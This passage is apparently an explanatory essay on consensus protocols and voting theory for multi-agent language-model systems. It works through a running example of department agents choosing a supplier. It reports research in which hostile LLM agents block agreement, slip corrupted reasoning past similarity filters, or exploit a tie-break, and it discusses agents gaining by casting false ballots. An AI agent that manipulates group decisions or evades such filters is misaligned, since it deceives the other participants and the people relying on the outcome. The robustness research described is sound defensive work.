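In Raft, a later protocol designed to be easier to understand, the participants agree on a sequence of commands, again without ranking them by preference. *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026) explains that the participants elect a leader, which takes all requests and copies them in order into everyone's log. Machines that start in the same state and carry out the same commands in the same order end up in the same state.

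Paxos can stall. If the sales agent starts proposal 2 before anyone has accepted proposal 1, the finance agent may retry with number 3, the sales agent with number 4, and so on forever. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that when messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement, validity and termination if even one participant might crash. Practical protocols use randomness or timeouts to make progress, and Lamport designed Paxos so that its safety does not depend on either.

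Paxos assumes that participants follow the protocol and gives them no preferences about which value wins. Lamport's legislators were "willing to pass any decree that was proposed", and he contrasts them with modern parliaments, where disagreement holds up business. A participant could change its opinion of a proposed value partway through without affecting the correctness proof, because the code prescribes the same next message regardless of that opinion.

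Participants who follow the protocol correctly can still agree on a bad value. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a leader that proposes a well-formed command to delete the only usable backup. Paxos and Raft would copy the command correctly to every machine, and every machine would carry it out.

### Approximate agreement, where numbers do matter

Some participants, such as clocks or temperature sensors, hold numbers that need not match exactly. In approximate agreement, all honest participants must end with values within a small distance ε of one another and inside the range of the honest starting values. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues published algorithms for this in 1986. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, describe the central step, a trimming filter in which each honest participant sorts the values it has received, discards the f lowest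 and the f highest, and computes its next value from the rest.

Suppose three honest participants hold the values 10, 12 and 14, and one liar reports 50. The plain average is 21.5, which is far above every honest value. With f = 1, the filter discards 10 and 50 and averages 12 and 14 to get 13. It loses an honest value along with the false one, but the result lies within the honest range. This is true whenever there are at most f liars. If a liar's value survives, the filter has removed f values at least as high, and at most f − 1 of those came from other liars, so at least one was honest. By the same argument, the filter has also removed an honest value at least as low, so the surviving value lies within the honest range.

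The liar can also tell different participants different things. Someone who hears 0 instead of 50 discards 0 and 14, and averages 10 and 12 to get 11. Whatever the liar sends, each honest participant ends the round somewhere between 11 and 13. The honest values, which were up to 4 apart, are now at most 2 apart. Another round brings them within 1 of each other and a third within 0.5, so the honest participants can get as close as they like, though they may never agree exactly.

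This procedure sorts and averages the values, so they must be numbers. It would work for the number of weeks to allow for installation, but not for the choice of supplier, since X and Z cannot be averaged.

### Participants who care about the result

The departments' agents do care which supplier wins, and Paxos lets them influence the choice. If no agent has accepted a supplier yet, the proposer can propose any supplier, so the sales agent can secure its favourite by being the quickest to propose. An agent that dislikes Z can refuse to answer, which looks like a crash to the others. With three agents, the protocol can continue if one refuses, but it halts if two do.

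The classical proofs count an agent that departs from the protocol because it wants X as faulty, just like one with a broken disk or a virus. The guarantee holds as long as no more than f participants care enough to cheat. That assumption is reasonable for computers in one company's data centre, but much less so for agents whose principals want different things.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) considers three kinds of participant, whose initials form BAR: Byzantine ones may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational ones follow it only if they benefit. Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service whose users store one another's files, and designed the protocol so that a rational user does best by following it. The selfishness they had in mind was mostly about saving resources such as bandwidth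 and disk space, rather than getting a particular value chosen.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, allowed for more general motives and for coalitions. Under their standard, no coalition of up to k participants can gain by departing from the protocol together, and up to t others who behave arbitrarily cannot harm the rest. If more than 3(k + t) participants could reach such an equilibrium with a trusted mediator, they can also reach it by sending messages to one another instead, and the protocol's designer need not know their utilities. Setting k to 0 gives the Byzantine bound of at least 3t + 1 participants. Protecting against one self-interested participant and one who behaves arbitrarily takes seven participants.

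But "gain" presupposes a utility function. The designer need not know what the participants want, but their preferences must be definite and stay fixed while the protocol runs. Consensus theory can ignore preferences only as long as it can assume that participants will follow the protocol regardless of what they want. If they follow it only when it suits them, the theory has to assume fixed preferences again, and Chopra and colleagues' complaint applies.

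### Small models asked to agree on a number

A language-model agent may also fail to follow the protocol for the simpler reason that it has only a prompt to go on. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game in which the agents had no stake in the outcome. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short written justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result counted as a valid consensus if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

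Of 600 runs without adversaries, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, reached it in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, so the agents failed on liveness much more often than on safety.

The prompt may have contributed, because it told agents to look at what most of the others were proposing, which is little help when eight agents have each proposed a different number. They needed a rule for breaking the tie, such as taking the smallest number, and the prompt didn't include one. They could have suggested a rule in their justifications, but they would then have had to agree on which rule to use.

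Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs when its prompt warned that the network might contain malicious agents, and in 75.4% when it did not, although no malicious agents were present in either case. The prompt without the warning also stated that every agent was honest and told the agents to trust one another, so some of the improvement may be due to that reassurance.

When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four real adversaries to eight honest agents, success fell sharply. The adversaries rarely got the group to agree on a bad number, but they often prevented it from agreeing at all. They did this even though they were weaker than the adversaries in classical theory, which can send different messages to different participants; these had to send the same message to everyone. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* found in its experiments that language-model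 agents were more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents, and more reliable as a result. But a group that is hard to mislead can still fail to reach agreement, which was the more common failure in Berdoz and colleagues' game.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The agents exchanged only numbers and saw only the previous round. There were always 15 honest agents. By the rule N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the total number of agents and B the number of adversaries, an algorithm that guarantees agreement exists for up to seven adversaries. The prompted agents often failed to agree with fewer. In one set of ten trials per condition, they agreed in seven trials with no adversaries, one with two adversaries and three with four. With six adversaries, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. These results do not contradict the theorem,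 which says only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that every set of instructions is one.

Anand and Pappas then had ordinary code apply the trimming filter to the numbers before the model saw them, and agreement rose to about 100%. This held even when there were no adversaries and the filter removed six values from each end. Without the filter, agents with no adversaries reached 60% agreement. With 15 agents, removing six values from each end leaves only two or three, so the code had removed most of the values before the model chose one.

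Anand and Pappas acknowledge that their adversaries were easy to filter out. The adversaries did not know about the filter and pushed towards 0 or 50, the values that trimming removes. An adversary that stayed within the range of the honest participants' values could get past the filter. This would do limited harm in the original algorithm, because a fixed formula produces the next value. Here a language model produced it, so the proof no longer covers that last step.

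Small models do in fact depart from averaging. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models of up to 9 billion parameters revised their confidence in a statement after hearing from another agent. He expressed each revision as a weight,

λ = (new value − old value) / (other agent's value − old value),

which lies between 0 and 1 if the model moves some of the way towards the other agent. An agent that starts at 0.6, hears 0.4 and moves to 0.65 has a weight of 0.05 / (−0.2) = −0.25. Dhayalkar found negative weights, as well as moves beyond anything the agent had heard. If participants can leave the range of the values around them by as much as δ, the gap between the highest and lowest can grow by 2δ in a round, and nothing guarantees that it will close. Moving away from a bad argument is a sensible way to treat a question of fact, so negative weights are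 not always mistakes. They do rule out the step on which the convergence proof relies.

### Stronger models

All of these failures come from small models, and larger ones do better at simply reaching agreement. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on either 0 or 1 when each could talk only to its neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 67% of runs. The task was easier than Berdoz and colleagues' game because it had no adversaries and only two possible values instead of 51. Even so, the results show that not all language models fail to agree, and the models that succeeded are now well over a year old.

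Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85% of the small instances but almost none in networks of 100 agents. Part of such a decline is expected even if each agent stays equally reliable, because a single dissenter makes the whole group fail. If each agent independently ended on the right value 97% of the time, a group of 4 would succeed in 89% of runs, a group of 16 in 61% and a group of 100 in 5%. The pattern of connections also matters. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, kept the model the same and found that an unsuitable network cut coordination success from above 90% to below 30%.

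Some small models can also coordinate if the task suits them. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle conflicts in which two or more pursued the same goal. Five of the seven models agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. The other two, both Llama models, agreed on 70.7% and 60.6%.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) reports an experiment on a slightly different question, using the most recent models, from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Four agents worked on the same staffing problem, each with one private fact, and exchanged estimates for ten rounds. They finished within one worker of each other for every role in 92.9% of runs when they could see one another's explanations, but in only 8.8% when they saw just the numbers. When the numbers came with a stock sentence containing no facts, the agents never reached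 agreement, so the extra text helped only when it contained information.

Gao never asked the agents to agree, so the 8.8% agreement rate does not show that they were unable to. Each agent was trying to get the right answer and kept its own estimate until another gave it a reason to change. In this setting, explanations brought the estimates closer together. In a harder version with six agents, one contract described twice and another that had been cancelled, agreement fell to 41.7% even with explanations. In 30% of those runs, the agents disagreed even though their median estimate was accurate.

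The results from Grötschla and colleagues and from Gao suggest that stronger models would do much better than 41.6% in Berdoz and colleagues' game without adversaries. Neither study included adversaries, so they provide little evidence about how those models would do with a liar in the group.

### Leaving the protocol to ordinary code

An engineer could rightly object to having language models improvise a consensus protocol for whole numbers. In Berdoz and colleagues' game without adversaries, a program of a few lines could have every agent send its starting number to all the others and then adopt the smallest number in the group. They would all hold the same valid number after a single exchange, in every run and for any size of group. Even the weakest model could take part, because it would only have to supply a starting number.

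Language models can also help write such programs. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, gave a coding agent a library of known techniques, a framework for building protocols and software for checking proofs. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, it designed and programmed a new protocol that was faster on average than the best existing ones, and proved its design safe. The proof does not cover liveness. A general-purpose coding agent without this support found only marginal improvements, and several of its versions stopped serving requests even though a majority of the machines were still running. The model is used only to develop the protocol. Once the protocol is running, ordinary code sends the messages and counts the votes.

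The objection has less force when the value is a plan or a piece of prose. Code can still ensure that everyone stores the same text, but somebody has to judge whether the text is good, and that will probably be the agents. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that a quorum voting on one leader's answer may approve a mediocre one while better answers go unread. In their system, several agents write answers simultaneously and others score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. Code then combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the evaluators' scores. A minority of dishonest evaluators cannot move this point arbitrarily far. Like the trimming filter, this protection depends on numbers, and it does not cover the step in which a language model scores the text.

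Honest evaluators can also be wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes participants that sign their messages, answer on time and follow every rule, yet approve an invalid change because they reasoned badly. Quorum overlap guarantees that any two quorums share an honest member, who will not confirm two conflicting values but may confirm a single bad one. If all the agents run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake, so a limit on the number of faulty participants offers little protection.

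The agents must first have voted for the same thing. If the finance agent writes "Z, once it has replaced its subcontractor" and the security agent writes "Z, but only with a different subcontractor", a program that compares texts character by character will count two proposals with one vote each.

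## When two answers count as the same, and when agreement is final

The finance agent answers "Z, once it has replaced its subcontractor" and the security agent answers "Z, but only with a different subcontractor". These answers ask for much the same thing, but classical consensus counts two values as the same only if their bytes are identical. It also treats agreement as permanent once a quorum has accepted a value.

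Neither convention suits written recommendations. The two texts contain twelve different words between them and share only "Z" and "subcontractor". A third text, "Z, but only with the same subcontractor", would share five of the nine different words between it and the security agent's text, but its condition would be the opposite. The agreement also may not last. If the sales agent points out that Z can't change subcontractors before the trade fair, the finance agent may waive its condition while the security agent switches to Y.

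Deciding whether two answers are the same was a problem long before language models, even when the answers were numbers. Engineers sometimes write several independent versions of a program and compare the outputs, so that a fault in one version shows up as a disagreement. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that versions can disagree even when none has a fault. If a controller must open a valve at 100 degrees, one version may compute 99.9999 and another 100.0001, and they will issue opposite commands because they rounded differently.

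### Waiting for a majority to settle

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* that Paxos and Raft do not suit language models because the models change their answers. In their example, three agents work on a problem whose answer is 13. They first answer (17, 17, 13), then read one another's reasoning and answer (13, 17, 13). A program that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17.

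Paxos would record 17 and keep it, even if the agents changed their minds a minute later. That conflicts with what Ruan and colleagues want, which is for the system to return a good answer, because 17 is wrong and the agents were about to discover the error.

They therefore change the requirements. They assume a function Q that gives every answer a quality score, which the agents never see. Validity now means that any answer the system outputs is at least as good as the best answer that some majority of the agents produced on their own. They replace agreement with the requirement that quality never falls. The system may output several answers over time, so it can output 17 and then 13, the better answer, but not the reverse.

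The Aegean protocol works in rounds. A leader sends the agents a task, waits for a majority to answer and sends the collected answers to everyone. Each agent reads them and replies with a revised answer, and the cycle repeats. The leader may output an answer from one round only after a majority has replied in the next. By then a majority holds a copy of the set containing that answer, so if the leader crashes, its successor will find the set in any majority it consults.

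The user can add a stability test that requires at least α agents to give equivalent answers in β consecutive rounds. Suppose there are three agents, and α and β are both 2. If two agents answer 17 in the first round and two answer 13 in the second, the count restarts, and the leader outputs 13 only if at least two agents give that answer again in the third. The proof that Aegean eventually outputs something does not cover this test, since a majority that kept switching answers would never pass it. The experiments used a limit of five rounds. The proofs also assume that agents may crash but never lie.

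Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a system that runs for up to a fixed number of rounds, waits for every agent in each one, and then takes a majority vote. With three commercial models, Aegean cut the average time per problem from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on school-level word problems and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on olympiad mathematics. Across all tests, Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times faster. The factor of 20 comes from locally run models under a load so heavy that the other system built up a queue. Much of the time saved comes from not waiting for slow agents. On one set of competition problems, the slowest model averaged 370.6 seconds a round and the fastest 5.8.

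Accuracy was 97% on the word problems, against 98% for the slower system, and 47% on the olympiad problems, against 49.5%. The stability test raised accuracy on the word problems from 85%, when one round of agreement was enough, to about 98%, when agreement had to last for two. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy further.

A stable answer can still be wrong. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that when the first majority in a debate was wrong, it survived to the end about twice as often as the agents corrected it.

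Other researchers have proposed different stopping rules. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) uses a threshold on entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents are split. Ordinary Shannon entropy is about 0.92 bits whether three agents answer (17, 17, 13) or (13, 17, 13), so on its own it would not show that the majority answer had changed from 17 to 13. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a language model scores how closely the agents' positions align after each round, and a statistical test decides when the scores justify stopping. The classical form of that test assumes independent observations, but successive rounds of one debate are not independent.

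### Whether agents adopt the best answer they see

Aegean's guarantee of quality rests on the assumption that an agent that reads a set of answers with their reasoning will produce an answer at least as good as every answer in the set. Every answer in a round is then at least as good as the best answer in the previous round, so quality never falls. The example of 17 and 13 violates this assumption, because the second agent still answers 17 after the exchange.

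Ruan and colleagues let a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B, read each other's work. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama changed its answer on 64% of questions, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1 changed 1% of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 62% to 63%. Ruan and colleagues conclude that weak models learn from better reasoning and strong ones filter out worse reasoning.

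The figures also fit a less favorable explanation, that the weak model defers to the strong one, which rarely changes its answer in response. A net gain of 36 correct answers from 64 changes means that at least 14 of the changes did not turn a wrong answer into a right one. Llama, the weaker model, finished 16 points above DeepSeek-R1. If both answered the same 100 questions, Llama ended up right and DeepSeek-R1 wrong on at least 16 of them. On any of those where Llama was right from the start, DeepSeek-R1 had seen the correct answer and kept its own.

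*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the assumption. Teams of language models fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told which member was the expert. The agents looked for a compromise when they should have deferred to the expert, and larger teams did worse. Without the assumption, Aegean still stops a discussion quickly and at a sensible moment, but nobody has proved that its later answers are at least as good as its earlier ones.

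### Agreeing on a meaning or only on a verdict

Most answers in those experiments were numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it was easy to tell whether two were the same. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) studied longer texts in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. Groups of ten agents, two of them hostile, judged whether evidence supported a climate claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and each agent explained its verdict in prose.

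A record of the verdict alone would not show whether the agents agreed on the reasons or contradicted one another. Xu and colleagues therefore built a protocol with three possible outcomes. A semantic commit certifies a verdict and a summary of the meaning behind it, a verdict commit certifies only the verdict, and otherwise the round aborts. Both kinds of commit need signatures from five of the ten agents.

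The semantic test compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The test requires five agents who gave the leading verdict and whose embeddings all lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of one embedding among the five. The protocol then computes a central point for the group, rounds it, and has the agents sign a digest, a short fingerprint of the result.

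Xu and colleagues proved that comparing meanings does not let the protocol commit in rounds where a count of verdicts is too close to trust, if both methods must guarantee that the certified verdict is the one with the most honest votes. For a count of verdicts, a lead of three is enough, because two hostile agents can account for at most two votes of it. The semantic test needs a group of at least seven agents to give the same guarantee. But if seven agents share a verdict, no rival verdict has more than three votes, so the lead is at least four and the count would have certified the round anyway. In 50 tasks, the two methods committed in the same rounds, which made up 72% of the total when the hostile agents wrote without seeing the honest texts and 64% when they read those texts first.

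The benefit of the semantic commit is a better record. Xu and colleagues imagined an auditor who has the record but not the agents' texts, and who must tell faithful accounts of the decision from accounts with altered reasoning. When the record stored an embedding instead of the digest, the auditor ranked an altered account as more suspicious than a faithful one 74% of the time. With only the verdict, or an ordinary cryptographic hash of the texts, the figure was 50%, the same as guessing. The advantage is modest, since at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful accounts, the auditor caught 21% of the altered ones.

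### Honest answers that lie too far apart

In a pilot with ten tasks, the hostile agents gave the same verdict as the honest majority, cited real evidence and corrupted only the reasoning. Between 70% and 100% of their texts entered the certified group, depending on the type of corruption.

The radius could not exclude the hostile texts because the honest texts were so spread out. The median honest text lay 0.528 radians from the centre of the others, but one in ten lay more than 0.992 radians away, well beyond the permitted 0.65. The median distance for hostile texts ranged from 0.58 to 0.85 radians, depending on the kind, so a radius wide enough to include nine tenths of the honest texts would also include the typical hostile text.

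Xu and colleagues' conclusion that no filter based on meaning can work when honest agents vary this much is too strong, given their other results. They also counted how many words each text shared with the words that most of the other agents had used. Over 50 tasks, this count caught between 38% and 80% of the hostile texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. The embeddings caught at most 8%. A hostile agent could defeat the word count by using the honest agents' vocabulary to say something different, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge but did not test.

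Changing what the agents could write had a larger effect than changing the filter. In a second pilot with eight tasks, the median honest distance was 0.430 radians for free prose and 0.020 for answers of at most six words. The distance for hostile texts barely changed, from 0.671 to 0.689. A form with fixed slots and no prose reduced the median honest distance only to 0.329.

At 0.020 radians the honest answers are nearly identical strings, so comparing bytes would work almost as well as comparing meanings. The short format makes answers comparable by leaving out most of what could differ. If the departments' agents could write only a supplier's name, finance and security would both write "Z", and nobody would know that each had attached a condition. An extra field for conditions would preserve that information, but the form's designer would have to realise in advance that conditions would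 matter.

### Three tests of sameness

The most predictable test is to compare answers in a fixed format. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle*, part of its developer documentation, describes how a blockchain platform does this when several computers ask language models the same question. To settle the result of a football match, a program checks that the winner and the score match exactly. It stores the analysis without comparing it, because two models will word their analyses differently. Quality scores from 0 to 10 may differ by one point, but a score of 0 means rejection and must match exactly.

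Exact comparison wrongly counts answers as different when they differ only in form. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", "the FBI" and "F.B.I.". Exact comparison also wrongly counts answers as the same when they match in the compared fields but conflict everywhere else, as when two agents recommend Z for incompatible reasons.

Text similarity measures can allow for differences in form, but they are unreliable at detecting small edits that change the meaning. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists edits that change what a sentence asserts while leaving most of it intact, such as swapping subject and object, attaching an adjective to a different noun or adding a "not". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research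 grants had a similarity of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

The supplier recommendations follow a general pattern. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured word overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. Reversed decisions had an average overlap of about 0.715 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.062. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two and restate it by replacing most of its words. Because of this habit, the paper warns, a test will make embeddings look worse at handling negation than they are unless it also includes reversals in new words and restatements that keep most of the original words.

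Unlike identity, similarity also does not carry over from one pair to the next. "Z, but only with a different subcontractor" is close to "Z, ideally with a different subcontractor", which is close to "Z, whichever subcontractor it uses", yet the first and last disagree. Xu and colleagues found that their own code accepted groups of texts linked by a chain of close neighbours, even if no single text was close to all the rest. Five of 73 semantic commits had no such central text. With a limit of 0.65 radians per link, the ends of a five-text chain could be 2.6 radians apart, or almost opposite.

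The remaining option is to ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. This works very well for short answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with exact rules on 99.31% of exam answers that were whole numbers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between a model and human raters on free-text legal answers. The model wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers, often because they were correct but short on detail, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. A protocol that used such a judge would miss real agreements more often than it would certify false ones.

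Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of grading against written criteria, the median answer of three language models matched 73 of the 84 wrong answers that a different kind of judge had given with confidence.

| Test | Typical wrong rejection | Typical wrong acceptance | Same result on every computer? |
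|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format, compared exactly | The same answer spelled differently | Answers that match in the compared fields and conflict elsewhere | Yes |
| Text similarity | A faithful restatement in new words | A small edit that reverses the meaning | Yes for word counts, only nearly for embeddings |
| Language model as judge | A correct answer that leaves out detail | An error that the judges share | No |

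The last column matters because participants in a consensus protocol have to reach the same decision separately. When Xu and colleagues recomputed their embeddings, some of the numbers changed by up to 0.00000036. A change that small has a negligible effect on comparisons of meaning, but any change to the input of a digest changes the digest completely. Rounding the numbers before computing the digest makes mismatches rarer, but a tiny change can still make a number near a rounding boundary round differently, as in Brilliant and colleagues' problem.

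When language models judge whether two texts match, honest participants may disagree. GenLayer resolves this by majority vote. One computer proposes a result, and the others each vote on whether it is acceptable. If the majority rejects it, another computer proposes a result, and if they never agree, nothing changes. GenLayer's *Equivalence Principle Mechanism* also describes challenges and appeals, so a disputed result may not be final immediately.

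### A tie that two hostile votes can create

Even when it is clear which answers count as the same, a protocol can still certify the wrong one. The agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment chose from only three distinct verdicts, but their protocol certified the wrong verdict in one of the 50 tasks. In that task, five of the eight honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. Both hostile agents voted "support", which tied the vote at 5–5.

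The protocol broke ties in a fixed order that put "support" first, so the honest minority's verdict won. The five "support" texts were similar enough to pass the semantic test, and five signatures were enough for a certificate, so the verdict received the strongest kind of commit the protocol offers. Two of the five agents behind it were hostile. Outvoting the honest majority, rather than exploiting the tie-break, would have taken a third.

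Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote before any commit. The share of rounds that committed fell from 90% to 88% when hostile agents wrote without seeing the honest texts, and stayed at 92% when they read those texts first. The rule removes the advantage of a tie but does not guarantee the honest verdict. If four honest agents say "insufficient", three say "support" and one says "refute", two hostile votes for "support" produce a 5–4 win. Requiring a lead of three votes would rule this out, but only 72% and 64% of rounds in the two settings would then commit.

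## Voting rules: rankings over a fixed list of options

A protocol that certifies the verdict with the most supporters chooses by vote. Voting theorists study whether that is a fair way to choose. They assume a fixed list of options, a fixed set of voters, and a complete ranking of the options from each voter. For the three departments, the options are X, Y and Z, and the voters are their three agents. Working out a ranking from a one-sentence brief is a separate problem, so we assume for now that each agent has a ranking.

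### Ballots without numbers

Most voting rules need only a ranking of the options from each voter, and some need less. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines five common voting rules.

| Rule | What counts on the ballot | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The first choice | The option with the most first choices |
| Borda | The whole ranking | The option with the most points, where the top place of m options earns m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and the last 0 |
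| Instant runoff | The whole ranking | The last option left after repeatedly dropping the one with the fewest first choices and passing its votes on |
| Copeland | The whole ranking | The option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests, with half a point for a tie |
| Approval | A set of acceptable options | The option with the most approvals |

Borda's points look like measurements, but the rule assigns them by position, however strong or weak the voter's preferences are.

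Some voting rules use numerical ratings, such as marks out of five, instead of rankings. In *RoundTable*, Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024) tested whether ratings work better for language-model agents. Three GPT-4o mini agents divided three goods among themselves, and each had a numeric utility function that favoured a different good. In each of ten rounds they exchanged messages, proposed divisions and voted. By the end, groups that rated the proposals had reached 79.9% of the highest possible total utility, compared with 78.4% for groups that ranked them and 79.6% for groups that voted by simple majority. The standard errors were about one point, so these differences mean little. In the first three rounds, ranking was slightly ahead of rating. The agents therefore lost little by submitting rankings, even though they had explicit numeric utilities. Only the unanimity rule did badly, at 48.5%,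 because the agents seldom all chose the same proposal.

### A cycle among the departments

Suppose the agents rank the suppliers as follows:

- Finance: X over Y over Z
- Security: Y over Z over X
- Sales: Z over X over Y

These rankings form Condorcet's cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all produce a three-way tie. Each supplier has one first place, one second and one third, so each gets one vote under plurality and three points under Borda. Each also wins one pairwise contest, which gives it one point under Copeland.

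The company could hold two votes, the first between two suppliers and the second between the winner and the remaining supplier. If the first vote is between X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. If it is between Y and Z, X wins overall, and if it is between Z and X, Y wins overall. The supplier left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the supplier.

With three voters, three options and all rankings equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible sets of ballots produce a cycle, or one in eighteen. Real preferences are not random, so the true frequency could be higher or lower.

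### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem concerns five conditions on a rule that combines the voters' rankings into one:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **Ordering.** The group's ranking is complete and transitive, as each voter's is.
- **Pareto.** If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.
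- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose preferences the group adopts whatever the others want.

He proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one. Comparing options in pairs by majority violates ordering, as the departments' cycle shows. Borda violates independence. In the cycle, it gives X and Y three points each. If the security agent then moves Z to the bottom and submits Y over X over Z, X has four points and Y still has three. X now ranks above Y, although no agent changed its order of the two. Always copying the finance agent's ranking meets the first four conditions but violates the fifth.

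Arrow's theorem applies to rankings from any source, including language models. Its conclusion is so severe partly because Arrow did not allow numerical ratings. If voters rated options on a common scale, adding up the ratings would give a transitive ranking, and the totals for X and Y would not depend on anyone's rating of Z.

Ratings escape the theorem only if a voter's rating of X stays the same when Z joins the list. Some models' strength of preference shifted when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio. If those models voted by rating, the outcome would again depend on irrelevant options, because adding one would change their ratings of the others.

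### When a false ballot pays

Suppose the company uses plurality and breaks ties alphabetically. If all three agents vote honestly, each supplier gets one vote and X wins, which is the security agent's worst outcome. If the security agent votes for its second choice, Z, instead of its favourite, Y, then Z wins by two votes to one. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof. Changing the tie-breaking order would only change which agent gains by voting dishonestly. If ties went to Y, the sales agent could gain by voting for X, and if they went to Z, the finance agent could gain by voting for Y.

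Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that the problem extends far beyond plurality. If a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship or there is some set of preferences for which a voter gains by casting a false ballot. Majority voting between two options does not have this problem, because a false ballot can only help the option the voter likes less.

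*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves open how difficult manipulation is. Bartholdi and colleagues argued in 1989 that manipulation threatens a rule only if a voter can feasibly compute the right false ballot. Computational difficulty offers no protection in a small committee, because a voter who knows the others' ballots has only six rankings of three options to try, or 120 rankings of five, and a short program can check them all. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) made this point about software agents long before they used language models. It added that agents with fixed voting strategies are more prone to manipulation.

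### One line and a median

Duncan Black found in 1948 that cycles can't occur if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when all voters see the options as lying along the same line, and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, no voter then ranks the middle one last. In the departments' cycle, each supplier comes last on somebody's ballot, so no ordering of X, Y and Z along a line makes the preferences single-peaked.

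In order of price, the suppliers are X, Z, Y. The security and sales agents' rankings are single-peaked along this order, but the finance agent's is not, because it puts Z, the middle option, last. If the finance agent ranked X over Z over Y instead, Z would beat both of the others by two votes to one. Z is the median of the three agents' favourites, and when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median favourite always beats every other option. According to *How Good Is a Two-Party Election Game?* (2020), the same result is the basis for the argument in the spatial theory of elections that the median voter determines what two competing parties offer.

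The median is also strategy-proof. Suppose the agents must settle the length of the contract, and finance wants 12 months, sales 24 and security 36. The median is 24. If the security agent claims to want 72 months, the median is still 24. The security agent can change the result only by claiming to want fewer than 24 months, which moves the result further from 36. Likewise, the finance agent can change it only by claiming to want more than 24, which moves it further from 12. The sales agent already gets the length it wants. If the company used the average instead, the security agent could get its 36 months by claiming to want 72.

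Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that every strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and uses only their favourite points is a median of this kind, sometimes with fixed extra points added to the voters' own. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) explains that researchers who study where to build a shared facility also widely use the median to make customers report their locations truthfully.

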